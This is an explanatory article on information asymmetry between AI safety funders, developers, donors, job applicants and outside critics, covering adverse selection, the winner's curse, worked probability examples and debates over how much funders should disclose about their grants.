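# Information asymmetry between AI safety funders or developers and their outside critics

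## What funders, developers, donors and critics each know

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another party lacks and cannot easily check. Economists developed the idea to explain ordinary markets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the examples of borrowers, who know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and managers, who know more than shareholders about how profitable their company is.

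AI safety research and policy work tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The organisation doing the work usually knows more about it than outsiders do. It may be a nonprofit research group funded by grants or a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Outsiders must decide whether to give it money, take a job there, or believe its account of its own work. A few large funders see more than the public does but less than the researchers do.

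### Hidden quality and hidden action

Hidden quality is the problem of judging whether the research on offer is any good. Hidden action is the problem of knowing what people do once they have the money, such as whether they spend a grant as they promised. In the classic case of hidden action, a tenant farmer knows how hard he works, but the landowner does not. A foundation that pays for two years of research on detecting deception in language models is in much the same position as the landowner. Economists call the resulting risk moral hazard, meaning that people may depart from what they agreed because nobody can observe them.

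An audit may confirm that a grant went on salaries and computing, as budgeted, without showing whether the research was worth doing. A glowing reference from a senior scientist is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't help a funder predict how the money will be spent next year. The stated purpose of a grant is often broad, too. Nearly every grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is for "general support", which leaves little to check the spending against. A donor who gives on those terms is trusting particular people. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to early projects, reasoned that donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended. When they stepped back in 2026, they therefore closed the fund instead of passing its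 name to a new team.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), by the economist George Akerlof, is the best-known account of how hidden quality affects a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers then offer even less. Economists call this adverse selection. Akerlof worked through a case in which nothing sells, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that at 3*p*/4, which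 is less than the price, so nobody buys.

Safety research is harder to judge than a used car, because the buyer of a lemon finds out within months, whereas much safety research aims to prevent harm from systems that do not exist yet. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the field's concerns may prove justified only in the future, which limits useful feedback on which strategies work. Track records are also hard to interpret. EA Funds, the programme that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. If that is right, a year without results is usual for good bets as well as bad ones. Some results are never published, because an experiment failed or a company wants to keep its methods private.

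Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods. A researcher two years into a new approach often doesn't know whether it will work, but does have evidence that outsiders lack, such as failed experiments and plans the group quietly dropped.

### The parties and the money

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so even Tuna and Moskovitz rely on Coefficient's employees to find and investigate grants.

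*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. (The total of over $1 billion for 2025 in Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*, covers all of Coefficient's causes.) Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

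Other long-standing funders are far smaller than Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and an algorithm converts the estimates into grant amounts. The 2025 round came to $34.33 million, about 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The fund estimates that its 2026 rounds will total $20 million to $40 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in all, which is a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in one month.

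Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged the imbalance in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where they described themselves and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct the two organisations' blind spots. The 2025 rows in an outsider's tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient gave roughly 70 per cent. Coefficient's share of the expected total for 2026 falls to a little over half, mainly because of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. These shares are approximate because some money appears in more than one row.

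The tally is also a small example of the problem, because outsiders cannot easily reconcile its figure for Coefficient's 2025 giving ($400 million) with Coefficient's own ($351 million). The compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds without knowing the total of the unlisted grants, while Coefficient counted by area of work.

Concentration may fall further. Berger told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to roughly $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Anthropic has since listed. But additional donors would not necessarily have independent interests. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends heavily on AI.

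Developers fund outside research as well as doing their own. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. Grantees range from single researchers to groups such as Redwood Research, for which Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years. The other parties are small donors, job applicants and outside critics. An outside critic is anyone, expert or not, who assesses an organisation without working for it, funding it or having access to its internal material.

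What each party can typically see looks roughly like this:

| | Grantee | Large grantmaker | Developer | Small donor | Job applicant | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grant databases | Public entries, own grants | Public entries, own unlisted grants | Public entries, own grants | Public entries | Public entries | Public entries |
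| Internal plans | Own | What applicants submit | Own | Rarely | Some, at interview | Rarely |
| Unpublished results | Own | Some, on request | Own | No | Rarely | Some, through colleagues |
| Staff turnover | Own | Partly | Own | Public departures | Public departures, and can ask | Public departures, word of mouth |
| Unreleased models | Only if a developer agrees | Rarely | Own | No | No | Only if a developer agrees |

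The databases are incomplete. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources, so it omits grants that funders never announced. When EA Funds and a grantee agree that the work needs privacy, EA Funds plans to leave the grant off the public list for its new Transformative AI Fund and report it only in aggregate.

### Who knows more than whom

A grantee knows more about its work than its funder does, and funders have little time to learn more. Mowshowitz (2025), who had served three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application even by working well beyond the required hours, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. Coefficient Giving has deliberately shortened its investigations because its leaders think transformative AI may be only a few years away. A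 typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation. The speed may well be worth it, but when Coefficient investigates less, it has to trust grantees more.

Experience in grantmaking doesn't necessarily close the gap. One of the managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work, and rarely have "deep" models of an area without many years of prior experience in it. This was a personal view that the other managers did not necessarily share.

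A funder in turn knows more than a small donor. EA Funds argues that a fund reads thousands of applications and follows what becomes of them, while an individual hears mostly about organisations with communications staff. EA Funds made this argument while raising money, and it conceded that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund can, though most small donors lack those connections. A departing chair of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund was operating.

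Small donors have also lost some of the help they had. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, another option for ordinary donors. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on donors' behalf, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund but decided it could not apply that evaluation to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team and scope.

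Developers have the clearest advantage on questions about their own models. When OpenAI announced its funding for the Alignment Project, it said frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A grantmaker can pay for computing, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

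But access to an organisation gives only one kind of knowledge, and a critic with specialist training may know more than the grantee and the funder together. A machine-learning researcher who has tried the same method may spot a weak comparison that the grantee missed and a grantmaker would not have thought to ask about. Campos and Schiff relay a similar criticism of two institutions that shaped the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The criticism was that only a minority of their members had backgrounds in technical AI research, so their concepts risked having little bearing on real systems. People who built such systems could judge that risk better than most donors, but they could still be wrong. Some of the institutes' concepts, including "alignment", are now standard in AI safety research and have entered policy.

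### Disagreement over the same facts

Some disputes would continue even after full disclosure. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, recommenders in three tracks could evaluate the same eligible applications and discussed them with each other during the round, but they sometimes recommended very different amounts. For PIBBSS, a research programme on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000.

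MIRI has the widest gap in the list, with $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, but it is a weak example. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and a conflict of interest could explain the low figure. The other sums measure opinion only roughly because an algorithm produces them, and recommenders as short of time as Mowshowitz will not all have read the same pages closely. Even so, missing documents are unlikely to explain an eightyfold difference, and the recommenders probably disagreed about what matters and what works.

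Coefficient Giving's staff admit that they were slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for such work. The advances were largely public, so Coefficient was slow mainly because it misjudged them.

It is useful to ask critics which document, if it existed, would change their minds. If a critic can name one, the problem is missing information, and disclosure could solve it. Otherwise, the critic would disagree even with the same information, and an organisation that replies "you would agree if you knew what we know" has misunderstood the objection. Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating every decision they dislike as a sign that someone is hiding something.

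A project may be missing from a funder's database because the funder thought it poor, never saw it, or liked it but didn't fund it. Coefficient Giving expects to turn down good proposals in favour of its most important bets. It also sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and gives some conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit. The funder knows which explanation applies, but a job applicant or small donor can't judge a project's quality from the missing grant alone.

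## How unequal information misdirects money and people

Donors who ignore the fact that a project lacks funding risk backing projects that better-informed funders turned down. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described this risk from inside the Long-Term Future Fund. ("Longtermist" projects aim to improve the long-term future, and many of them concern AI.) New grantmakers were appearing at the time, and some rich donors wanted to choose projects themselves. Linch welcomed both developments, but warned that if a project is well known in the community and still has no money, other grantmakers have quite possibly assessed and rejected it.

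### What the Long-Term Future Fund saw

Linch illustrated the warning with real rejections, but disguised them so heavily that outsiders can't check them. In one, an academic proposed research that the application described as new. None of the fund's managers knew the field, so Linch found a respected scientist in an adjacent one, who said that this line of research was common. Another application was full of buzzwords and came with endorsements from community members, but the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier grant, or no results and no explanation. In another case, a different funder told Linch about serious problems with a project leader's professional competence.

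A donor who read only the application would have missed most of this, and many of the projects later got money elsewhere. Several donors told one of the fund's managers that they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would back it too, but more slowly. The manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected some of these projects.

Linch gave five reasons why the fund seldom publishes its grounds for rejection. The assessments may contain private information. Writing them up takes time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. Other funders might give a subjective judgement too much weight and copy it. Promising people might not apply if the fund shared negative information about applicants. Finally, other funders often don't ask whether the fund has seen a project, and applicants don't always mention it. This last reason hardly justifies secrecy,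 and one commenter suggested, and Linch agreed, that a standard question on application forms would help. But even an honest applicant may have little to report, because the fund didn't usually explain rejections in detail. Linch once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but, on advice, never sent it.

The fund's private information could also mislead. Linch noticed some "yellow flags" in one applicant's history and started to investigate, but learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. A donor who treated the fund's doubts as decisive would have needlessly rejected this applicant.

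The examples probably make secrets look more important than they are. Linch chose them partly because they involved possible harm, and said that most rejections were based on a judgement that the likely results didn't justify the cost.

### How much a rejection should count

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects are good, and that an informed funder accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The funder then rejects 4 good projects and 72 bad ones, so only about 5 per cent of the rejected projects are good.

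Now suppose a donor correctly judges 70 per cent of good projects and 70 per cent of bad ones. A project the donor likes has about a 37 per cent chance of being good if nobody has assessed it before, but only an 11.5 per cent chance if the informed funder has already rejected it.

| Out of 100 projects | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Funder accepts | 16 | 8 | 67% |
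| Funder rejects | 4 | 72 | 5% |
| Donor likes, no earlier assessment | 14 | 24 | 37% |
| Donor likes, funder has rejected | 2.8 | 21.6 | 11.5% |

The donor has the same favourable impression in both cases, but a donor who doesn't know about the rejection will be about three times too optimistic. A second favourable opinion, independent and as reliable as the donor's own, would raise the rejected project's chances to 23 per cent, only slightly better than those of a project picked at random.

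The calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent given the project's quality, meaning that once we know whether a project is good, knowing the funder's opinion doesn't help us predict the donor's. Real judgements overlap, because funders and donors read the same applications and call the same referees. This overlap makes a rejected project that the donor likes less likely to be good than the calculation suggests. In the extreme case, every good project that impresses the donor also impresses the funder, so a rejected project that the donor likes must be bad.

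A donor who knows something the funder doesn't is much better placed to judge a project the funder rejected. If the donor knows the researchers well enough to be right 90 per cent of the time, a rejected project they believe is good has a one in three chance of being so. This is why Mowshowitz advises people to give where they have local knowledge, and especially to support work that large donors find hard to assess.

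If the funder never saw the project, or rejected it for a reason unrelated to quality, such as running out of money, the donor can return to a 37 per cent chance that the project is good. Often the donor knows only that the project has no grant. If the funder sees half of all projects, an unfunded project that the donor likes has a 27 per cent chance of being good. Learning why it has no grant would raise that figure to 37 or lower it to 11.5, so a short email to the funder may be more useful than another hour with the application.

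### The winner's curse

Donors can also make mistakes when nobody is hiding anything. Whoever values something most highly tends to have overestimated it, which is known as the winner's curse. If five funders estimate a project's value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will on average be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the funder who made it is the most likely to pay for the project.

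Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, counts adverse selection among the three most important things for a new grantmaker to understand, and thinks most of it is the winner's curse or something close to it. If others could have funded a project, a grantmaker's money makes a difference only if they all declined, so the grantmaker should ask how good the project is likely to be given that they did. Stein-Perlman's main remedy is to check with grantmakers and experts who may know more, though this can fail because they may have to keep some of their reasoning secret or may not have time to explain it. Stein-Perlman also advises marking down projects that look excellent but are very uncertain, since a donor who picks whatever looks best will tend to pick overestimates. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that many of these points come from reasoning in advance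 rather than experience of making grants.

JamesÖz (2026), a funder in other cause areas, describes a cruder adjustment in *What I didn't expect about being a funder*: cutting the stated goals of 95 per cent of groups by at least half before considering how valuable they would be. JamesÖz also wrote that bad news about organisations always seemed to come through informal channels, not from the organisations themselves. Small donors without such channels see the stated goals without hearing the bad news.

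### Rare successes and harmful grants

Austin Chen, founder of the funding platform Manifund, replied to Linch that adverse selection might not deserve much of a funder's effort. He compared longtermist funding to early start-up investing, where missing the one Facebook matters far more than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman objected that a grant, unlike an investment, can do more harm than losing the money. For example, it might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone with poor judgement about infohazards (true information whose spread could cause harm).

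Chen answered with two made-up sets of results for 100 projects. In the optimistic set, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about zero, totalling +600. In the pessimistic set, two projects are worth +1000 each, three are worth −1000 each and the rest are worth about zero, totalling −1000. Chen agreed that careful filtering matters a lot in the pessimistic case, but thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. The best projects also don't necessarily look good at first. Manifold, a company Chen had helped to run, "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied for one early grant. It got that grant, but two other programmes turned it down.

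On the hopeful figures, a fund that screened out all four harmful projects would gain 400. But if the screening had more than a 40 per cent chance of also removing the one great success, the fund would do better to back every project. On the gloomy figures, a fund that stopped the three harmful projects would raise its total from −1000 to +1000 even if it also lost one of its two successes. Neither set of figures includes the cost of the grants.

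The same dispute affects whether a donor should back a rejected project that has an 11.5 per cent chance of being good. If bad projects only waste money, backing it makes sense when a good project is worth at least nine times its cost. For a project that nobody has assessed, a little under three times is enough. If each bad project also does harm equal to its cost, the rejected project needs a return of about sixteen times its cost. Chen's argument is therefore strongest for research whose worst outcome is an unread paper. It is much weaker for public advocacy or work with dangerous information, the areas Kaufman's examples come from.

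### What funders tell one another

Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a grants programme, asked in a comment on Linch's post why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Linch was already working on one. The Long-Term Future Fund and a team at what is now Coefficient Giving had been sharing information about applications fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection made this hard in most cases.

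Such a channel would help the donors who thought they were acting before the fund did, and make it harder for someone who had faked data to move from one funder to the next. Using it would also take time. Chen thought checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000, but Manifund had done so for only 2 of about 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

A commenter called Yellow pointed out that most of Linch's reasons for not publishing rejections also count against sharing them privately. One of Linch's applicants had failed partly because an acquaintance of Linch's thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour. If funders shared that opinion privately, it could reach every funder the applicant approached, and the applicant would have no chance to answer it. Yellow thought funders should expose plagiarism and faked data publicly, but should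 mostly form their own subjective judgements. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

Linch's answer was to share mainly what the next funder couldn't easily find out, including judgements of unpublished work, conclusions from an investigation into someone's character, and expert opinion from a field that funder didn't know. Linch would not pass on the bare fact that an application had fallen below the fund's bar, or anything an applicant had said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had stopped a project. This would reduce the spread of careless opinions, but an applicant still couldn't correct a mistaken conclusion about their character without knowing it existed.

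Funders can also draw different conclusions from the same finding. Linch treated the academic's supposedly new line of research as a question of character because the application had misdescribed the work. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund argues in *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* that lack of novelty is often a poor reason to reject a project. The people who published similar work may have left the field or may not want to take it further, while the applicant is offering to do it full time. A funder needs to hear what the scientist said, not only that Linch said no, to decide whether the finding matters.

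Close coordination may also lead funders to make the same mistakes, as Linch acknowledged. In the worked example, one funder supports 16 of the 20 good projects and 8 bad ones. If a second funder is equally able, judges independently and can pay for a project alone, the two together support about 19 good projects and 15 bad ones. If the second funder copies the first, the numbers stay at 16 and 8. Whether three more good projects are worth seven more bad ones depends on how much harm bad projects do, which Chen and Kaufman disagreed about.

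Two platforms launched in 2026 try to spread information without forcing funders to agree. Mowshowitz (2026) recommended one of them in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He feared that new donors would by default give much of their money to cautious regranting organisations that worry about negative selection and "make correlated mistakes". Lightcone Commons lets participating funders see all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. Habryka (2026) explained in *Lightcone Commons* that no funder or evaluator can block another funder's grant. The platform also imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so donors can find projects that those funders have seen.

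Small donors are still left out, because Habryka wants participants who have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, so they are paid directly for recommending projects, while a warning earns them money only if it makes funders trust their other recommendations more.

The other platform, grantmaking.ai, is open to the public. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) complained that experienced grantmakers' opinions stay in private conversations and never reach new funders. Reviewers on the site post their favourite projects with explanations, and Brooks promised to publish every application, review and decision in the first $1 million round. But Brooks hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, which could harm people, and was considering showing them only to verified funders.

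Praise is much easier to publish than criticism. Manifund believes that early public comments from two of its regrantors (people who give away money on a donor's behalf) probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If public databases include praise but not criticism, new donors will learn which projects people admire but not which ones other funders turned down.

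### How little time informed people have

Sharing opinions about a project helps only if somebody has looked at it closely. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking, and most of them have little time for any one application. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022) argues that spending little time on each application is usually right, since strong applications will get money anyway, weak ones won't, and most borderline projects are borderline because they wouldn't have much effect either way.

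That may be a sensible use of a grantmaker's time, but it makes a rejection less informative to everyone else. Suppose the funder in the worked example decides in a hurry and accepts only 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. A rejected project that the donor likes then has a 23 per cent chance of being good, twice the earlier figure.

Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are well placed by most standards, but they are still short of time. In 2024 each had well over 100 applications and controlled roughly $1 million. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) said that he read most applications once, looked selectively at the supporting documents, and at best usually managed a call of 30 to 60 minutes. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project, or when he could verify a big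 accomplishment. He answered "Oh, hell yes" to the question of whether this favoured insiders over outsiders. He tried to correct for it, but thought he probably hadn't done enough.

Mowshowitz reported that by 2026 over 200 applications remained after an initial filter. The fund expected recommenders to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Another recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that they had probably not read any application in full, and that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. Recommenders also lacked information that professional grantmakers had about particular organisations, and the fund may not have been set up to deal with adverse selection.

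The head of the organisation that runs the fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the deeper investigations. That works out at 36 minutes per proposal if they did nothing else. The critic still thought the fund's decisions were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Some donors respond by avoiding projects that others can judge better. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* (2023), a Manifund regrantor describes passing over some exciting projects because other people could evaluate them more easily, and backing people who hadn't been looking for money until the regrantor approached them. People who haven't applied for funding can't have been rejected by other funders, so approaching them avoids much of the adverse selection problem, but the donor has to know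 them already.

### Choosing an employer by prominence

Job applicants usually know less than any of these funders. Newcomers to technical AI safety tend to apply to the most prominent organisations, as the Omega series of anonymous critiques complained in 2023. Money, press coverage or a long list of publications can make an organisation prominent even if its research is mediocre. Much of the criticism circulates in private conversations that junior people rarely hear.

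A large grant is some evidence that a project is good. In the worked example, two thirds of funded projects are good, compared with a fifth of all projects. Choosing a funded employer over a random one is sensible, but the applicant will still join a bad project one time in three. An organisation's size and fame may add less evidence than they seem to, because both can follow from the grant. Manifund says that its public write-ups help grantees with hiring as well as fundraising, and a group with more staff can publish more and attract more attention. Someone impressed by an organisation's funding, size and fame may therefore be relying on an opinion that one grantmaker formed in half an hour.

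Applicants also can't rely on Chen's argument about rare successes, because a researcher has one job at a time and may spend years in it, while a fund can support a hundred risky projects at once. The chance that an employer is bad therefore matters more to an applicant than to a donor with the same information.

Adverse selection can affect vacancies too. People with friends at an organisation hear when a team no longer has a clear direction, and may turn down a job there or leave, so the post stays open for someone who hasn't heard. But a vacancy can just as easily mean the organisation is growing. Applicants can ask the employer why the last person left, then ask that person the same question.

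Unexplained rejections can also put people off a whole field. Linch often heard that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't support work on some cause or in some place. This was rarely true. Usually the managers hadn't thought the applicants were a good fit for the work. Linch advised people to apply even if the fund had rejected everyone else in the area.

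## The case for relying on informed insiders

Funders could publish the reasons for their grants so that their private knowledge doesn't mislead donors and job applicants. Holden Karnofsky spent almost a decade trying to do that. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he left in 2024. He came to think that a funder should explain its broad thinking in public, but should expect most of its useful criticism to come from knowledgeable people it already talks to.

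### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2007 Karnofsky wrote that when large foundations kept their data and reasoning confidential, all he saw was "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He later explained that he had thought knowledge was so widely spread that nobody could predict who would have something useful to say, so a funder should show its reasoning to as many people as possible. He had also thought that foundations had little to lose from publicity, because they don't answer to the public, and that they mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

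In *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that running a funder had made him more sympathetic to other funders, whose silence he no longer found puzzling. Writing about a grant's results meant writing about the organisation that received it, and some write-ups took weeks or months of negotiation. Charities could withdraw from a GiveWell review even after staff had drafted the assessment, and GiveWell then published only that they had declined to take part. Karnofsky still judged that transparency was worth the difficulty. Writing exposed mistakes in GiveWell's own thinking, and published reasons helped new donors learn and allowed spot checks. He doubted that any reader checked most of GiveWell's claims, but anyone could pick one that looked odd and follow the links and footnotes to the evidence.

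Until 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) ended that default. Open Philanthropy would still write in detail about many grants, especially those that best represented its thinking. It would also keep its database, publish annual reviews and explain important changes of strategy. Staff began to say "openness" instead of "transparency", because the latter suggested they would explain everything.

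Karnofsky gave his fullest defence of the change in 2017. He argued that most useful criticism comes from a small number of people who know the subject well and follow the funder's work closely. Outsiders might do better if they had the same information, but a funder can't easily share it, because the funder's reasons rest on long experience and many private conversations with experts. Publishing more can also harm grantees, and careless publishing can damage the funder's relationships with its best critics. He concluded that a funder should publish enough to show how it thinks and rely mainly on its network to find its mistakes.

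Karnofsky knew that outsiders might suspect a simpler explanation for his change of mind: he had wanted public discussion when he was an outsider desperate for information, and valued it less once he could get the information privately. He admitted that this was part of the reason, though he thought the other reasons mattered more. One commenter replied that many people stop looking for sharp changes of course as they grow older and more influential, and they explain this in various ways, so any one explanation deserves suspicion. Karnofsky agreed and said he worried about his views hardening, but he doubted that public debate would do much to prevent it. His admission doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that the argument needs better support than his own sense of what changed his mind.

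### Where useful criticism comes from

Karnofsky's main evidence was his own experience. After nearly ten years of publishing, he struggled to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new point and changed his or his colleagues' views. They had often changed their views, but usually because of people they knew. He had badly wanted this long trial of public writing to succeed, and few other funders have tried anything similar.

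But the record includes only criticism that persuaded the funder. Karnofsky acknowledged that outside critics may often have been right, and that his team may have failed to learn from people who thought and wrote differently. A funder that wrongly dismisses good outside arguments will remember very few, and so will a funder that never received any.

Several commenters thought Karnofsky was also crediting private relationships for useful criticism that began with public work. Someone might read a funder's public work, study it closely and start talking to the staff. Karnofsky would then count this person as a member of his informed network, even though they might never have got in touch without the public work. Karnofsky replied that this had happened in some cases, but that a funder could attract such people without explaining every decision. He also wondered how the next generation of informed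 critics would develop if all the important conversations happened offline.

Broad essays may well be enough to interest future critics, but those critics will probably struggle to learn to judge grants without reading how someone judged particular ones. If they can learn that only by working for a funder or befriending its staff, newcomers to the network will mostly be people its members already know.

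Vipul Naik, another commenter, objected that Karnofsky had tried only one kind of openness, publishing long documents and waiting for responses. Software developers who share their code publicly on GitHub make each change visible as they go. Strangers find and fix many bugs in some of these projects and ignore others completely, so a developer whose two projects were ignored could not conclude that public code is useless. Karnofsky replied that he had described only his own experience and made no claim about transparency in general.

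Another commenter thought people might not bother to write careful comments for a funder that doesn't seem to want them. The start-up investor Y Combinator promises to read every application, but founders know that most investment firms pay little attention to proposals from strangers. A firm that gets only weak proposals through its website therefore shouldn't conclude that good founders never apply that way. Karnofsky pointed out that Open Philanthropy had published lists of questions and asked for help with them. His many good discussions with clever people outside the organization had also helped him see which assumptions were most controversial, but had seldom given him a new consideration.

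Grilo (2024) revived the dispute in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants* by asking for longer explanations. One participant said that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times in response to public feedback. GiveWell publishes its calculations in spreadsheets, so a stranger can find a questionable number and suggest a correction. Perhaps outsiders are better at correcting a calculation than at improving a strategy, in which case Karnofsky's experience is a poor reason to withhold the calculations.

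Evidence from after 2016 can't settle whether outsiders' comments are useful, because Open Philanthropy published much less for them to correct. A funder that publishes one paragraph about a grant and receives no useful comments learns almost nothing about how people would have responded to five pages.

### What an explanation costs

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote two blog posts about why risks from advanced AI were an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. He reported that they took more than 70 hours of his time, as well as other people's time, and still gave only a broad outline of the reasons.

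Part of this difficulty came from the kind of grant Open Philanthropy had chosen to make. GiveWell looks for charities whose case it can make with public, checkable evidence. Open Philanthropy dropped that requirement so that it could take bigger risks, which made its reasons harder to explain. It had also separated its public write-ups from the internal documents grantmakers used to recommend grants. This saved grantmakers time but removed a benefit Karnofsky had stressed in 2014, when he said much of the time GiveWell spent on public writing went into checking its own thinking.

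Seventy hours overstates the time needed to explain one grant, because the two posts covered a whole field and a funder can refer back to them for years. Even at 70 hours per grant, the work would not overwhelm a large funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, and about 70 staff. Explaining every grant would take 15,820 hours, or nearly nine people working full time for a year of 1,800 hours. At ten hours per grant, one person could do most of it in a year.

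The possible gain is large in comparison. The average grant in that count is about $1.8 million. At $200 an hour, 70 hours of staff time cost $14,000, so an explanation would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 125 chance of preventing the waste of another grant of the same size. This assumes that a funder can simply buy more staff time. Coefficient Giving has shortened even its own investigations to save time, so it would probably value an experienced grantmaker's hour at far more than $200. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the benefit to everyone who might learn from the explanation.

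A small fund has a better excuse than a large one for not explaining every grant. Linch told Grilo that the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 200 grants a year, while EA Funds had two full-time employees and some contractors. The fund had written fairly detailed reasons when a round contained only 27 grants. Grilo estimated that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, published 52 times as many words per dollar as EA Funds. Linch thought this comparison was unfair because Charity Entrepreneurship had more staff and wrote perhaps four to eight in-depth reports a year, and because word counts don't measure how much readers learn. Explaining every grant would have meant writing 500 to 1,000 pages a year, and Linch asked which existing work to drop, a hard question for an organisation with two full-time employees. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, makes about three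 public AI safety grants a year for each member of its AI safety staff.

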